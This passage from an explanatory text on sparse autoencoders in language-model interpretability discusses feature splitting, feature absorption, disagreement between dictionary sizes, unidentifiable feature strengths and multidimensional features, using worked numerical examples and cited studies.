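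The sparsity penalty can cause splitting even if the model has a general feature. Suppose every text about San Francisco contains a direction g of length 1, and each landmark adds its own direction of length 0.5, perpendicular to g and to the other landmarks' directions. An autoencoder with one latent for the city and one for each landmark needs a total strength of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 to represent a landmark. If each landmark instead has a single latent along the sum of g and its own direction, the strength is √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12, so the penalty is lower.

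Both dictionaries rebuild the vectors exactly, but the combined latents have a lower penalty. Any two of them have a cosine of 1/1.25 = 0.8, because each contains g. The dictionary of combined latents has no separate latent for San Francisco, although the model represents the city as a single direction. If the dictionary had only one latent, the best choice would lie close to g.

Splitting can also be informative, since the finer latents may capture real differences. Bricken and colleagues think the close directions of split latents reflect how the model arranges its features. Whether eleven latents are better than one therefore depends on how much detail a researcher needs.

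### Absorption of special cases

A general latent can also remain but stop responding to some of its cases because a more specific latent responds to them instead. Researchers call this feature absorption. The latent for Arabic script may be an example. It failed to respond to five examples of "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another latent specific to Arabic script was active in exactly those places. Bricken and colleagues described the latents as working together and did not call this absorption.

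The arithmetic is similar to that for splitting. Let ordinary Arabic tokens have the vector g, of length 1, and let "al-" have g + s, where s is perpendicular to g and has length 0.5. Two dictionaries can represent both vectors exactly:

| Latent directions | Total strength for ordinary tokens | Total strength for "al-" | Is the general latent active on "al-"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| g and s | 1 | 1.5 | Yes |
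| g and g + s | 1 | 1.12 | No |

The penalty favours the second dictionary. Its general latent could use the readout g − 4s, which gives 1 for ordinary tokens and 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0 for "al-".

Someone who used the general latent to detect Arabic would miss the article "al-", although the model's vector still contains all of g. A readout along g itself would give 1 in both cases. In a real model, a readout trained on other Arabic tokens could help explain such a gap. The autoencoder probably caused the gap if the readout also works on "al-", but if it fails, the model may represent the article differently.

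The usual tests can easily miss absorption. Templeton and colleagues could check whether a concept was present when its latent was active, but had difficulty measuring whether the latent was active whenever the concept was present.

### Dictionaries of different sizes disagree

If a model had one correct list of features, larger dictionaries should eventually settle on it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete, and made up of units that cannot be divided further.

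They first moved latents between dictionaries for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. If adding a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one reduces the error, the smaller one lacked that information. If the error increases, the smaller dictionary already had the information and now counts it twice. They sorted the latents by cosine similarity, which predicted these effects fairly well. Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half that size. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. The larger dictionary therefore contained information missing from the smaller one, as well as finer versions of its latents.

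Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large GPT-2 dictionary to see whether those directions were themselves sums of other directions. It had 2,304 latents and used about four for each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein split into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with E. Given descriptions of a direction's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right direction out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

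This suggests that many latents in large dictionaries are combinations, but the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The Einstein latent may also contain something specific to him. It is also unclear whether the parts are indivisible, because they depend on the sparsity setting and size chosen for the second autoencoder, and a larger one might divide them differently.

There is also evidence that the latents are more than accidents of training. Bricken and colleagues trained another transformer from a different random start and found a latent for Arabic script whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of the original. Arora and colleagues found close matches for a large share of their word directions when they repeated the search. These results don't contradict Leask and colleagues, because the repeated runs used the same method and a dictionary of similar size, so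 they didn't test whether the latents depend on dictionary size.

Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Their evidence comes from two fairly small models and doesn't include dictionaries as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

### When the vector can't identify its features

An autoencoder with the right dictionary size can still find the wrong feature strengths. In the example with three directions 120 degrees apart, the directions add up to zero, so increasing all three strengths equally leaves the vector unchanged. Strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 give the same vector as 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so no method can tell from the vector alone which set produced it.

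*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the first set of strengths as an example. The autoencoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0, so two of the three features disappear. In another example, feature 1 has a dimension to itself and features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions. True strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 become 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so feature 1 looks like the strongest when it is the weakest.

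Cui and colleagues prove that a simplified autoencoder recovers the true features when they are so rare that two are almost never present at once. They assume that features are independent and never overlap positively, and they leave out the constants and the sparsity penalty. Language models don't meet the rarity condition, because hundreds of latents may be active on one token. But directions in thousands of dimensions can overlap much less than three directions in a plane, so the theorem doesn't show how large the errors are in practice.

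Cui and colleagues partly address this problem by giving less weight to errors in coordinates that mix more features, and they report that the resulting latents are easier to interpret.

### Features with several dimensions

An autoencoder describes a model as a list of single directions, which suits properties that are either present or absent better than it suits a circle of weekdays. If the seven days were evenly spaced, an autoencoder with one latent per day could rebuild every point exactly by activating one latent at a time. But the list would contain seven separate items, and only the angles between their directions would show the order of the days. Engels and colleagues therefore had to group similar latents before they could see the circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

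A continuous property does not divide naturally into a fixed number of latents. In Llama 2 7B, the release dates Modell studied lie on a curve that bends through several dimensions, and the locations of American places lie on a similarly curved surface. His method learns which functions of a date or location a linear readout can predict, such as whether a song came out in the 1980s.

These functions are unique only up to a rotation. When Modell rotated the location functions to make them sparse, with each one close to zero for most places, many of them corresponded to individual states. A different rotation would give functions that vary smoothly across the whole country and describe the same surface equally well. The list of states therefore results partly from the preference for sparse functions, since the model's vectors are the same in either case.

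The method needs known values, in this case the dates of 29,503 songs, films and books and the coordinates of 17,381 places, so it can't find a property that nobody has thought to label. Finding such properties is the main advantage of an autoencoder. In 2026, Modell described isolating features with several dimensions as a relatively unexplored problem, and the only earlier method he knew of was the grouping by Engels and colleagues.

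### What happens to a shared property

Leask and colleagues give an example with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, and use only one. If all six basic directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the total strength of the active latents falls from 2 in the small dictionary to √2 (about 1.41) in the larger one. The penalty is therefore lower with nine latents, although they add no information.

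The property "blue" then has no latent of its own, but it can still be recovered from the latents' directions. The directions of two latents have a cosine of 0.5 if they share a colour or a shape, and 0 if they share neither. Subtracting the average of all nine directions from the average of the three blue ones cancels the shapes and leaves a direction that separates blue from the other colours. One could turn a blue square red by subtracting the "blue square" direction and adding the same amount of the "red square" direction.

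The same could happen to properties that several relations share. A model may use one "female" direction for mothers, sisters and aunts, while a large dictionary has a separate latent for each. A researcher who only compared active latents would conclude that the relations have nothing in common. So the lack of overlap between the 20 strongest latents for "boiling water" and the 20 strongest for "100 °C" is weak evidence that the model represents them separately.

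Correlated properties are especially likely to merge into one latent, because a combined latent reduces total activation strength only when both properties are present. If kind people in the training text are usually honest, a latent for both properties would often be useful. That latent could look like a single feature even if the model can represent kindness and honesty separately.

The number of latents found may also depend on the size of the dictionary. Wang and colleagues found ten misalignment latents in GPT-4o that were somewhat similar to each other, as split latents would be, so a smaller dictionary might have produced fewer. Steering tests like those of Vetter and colleagues can show that a direction influences behaviour, but not whether it belongs to a unique set of features.
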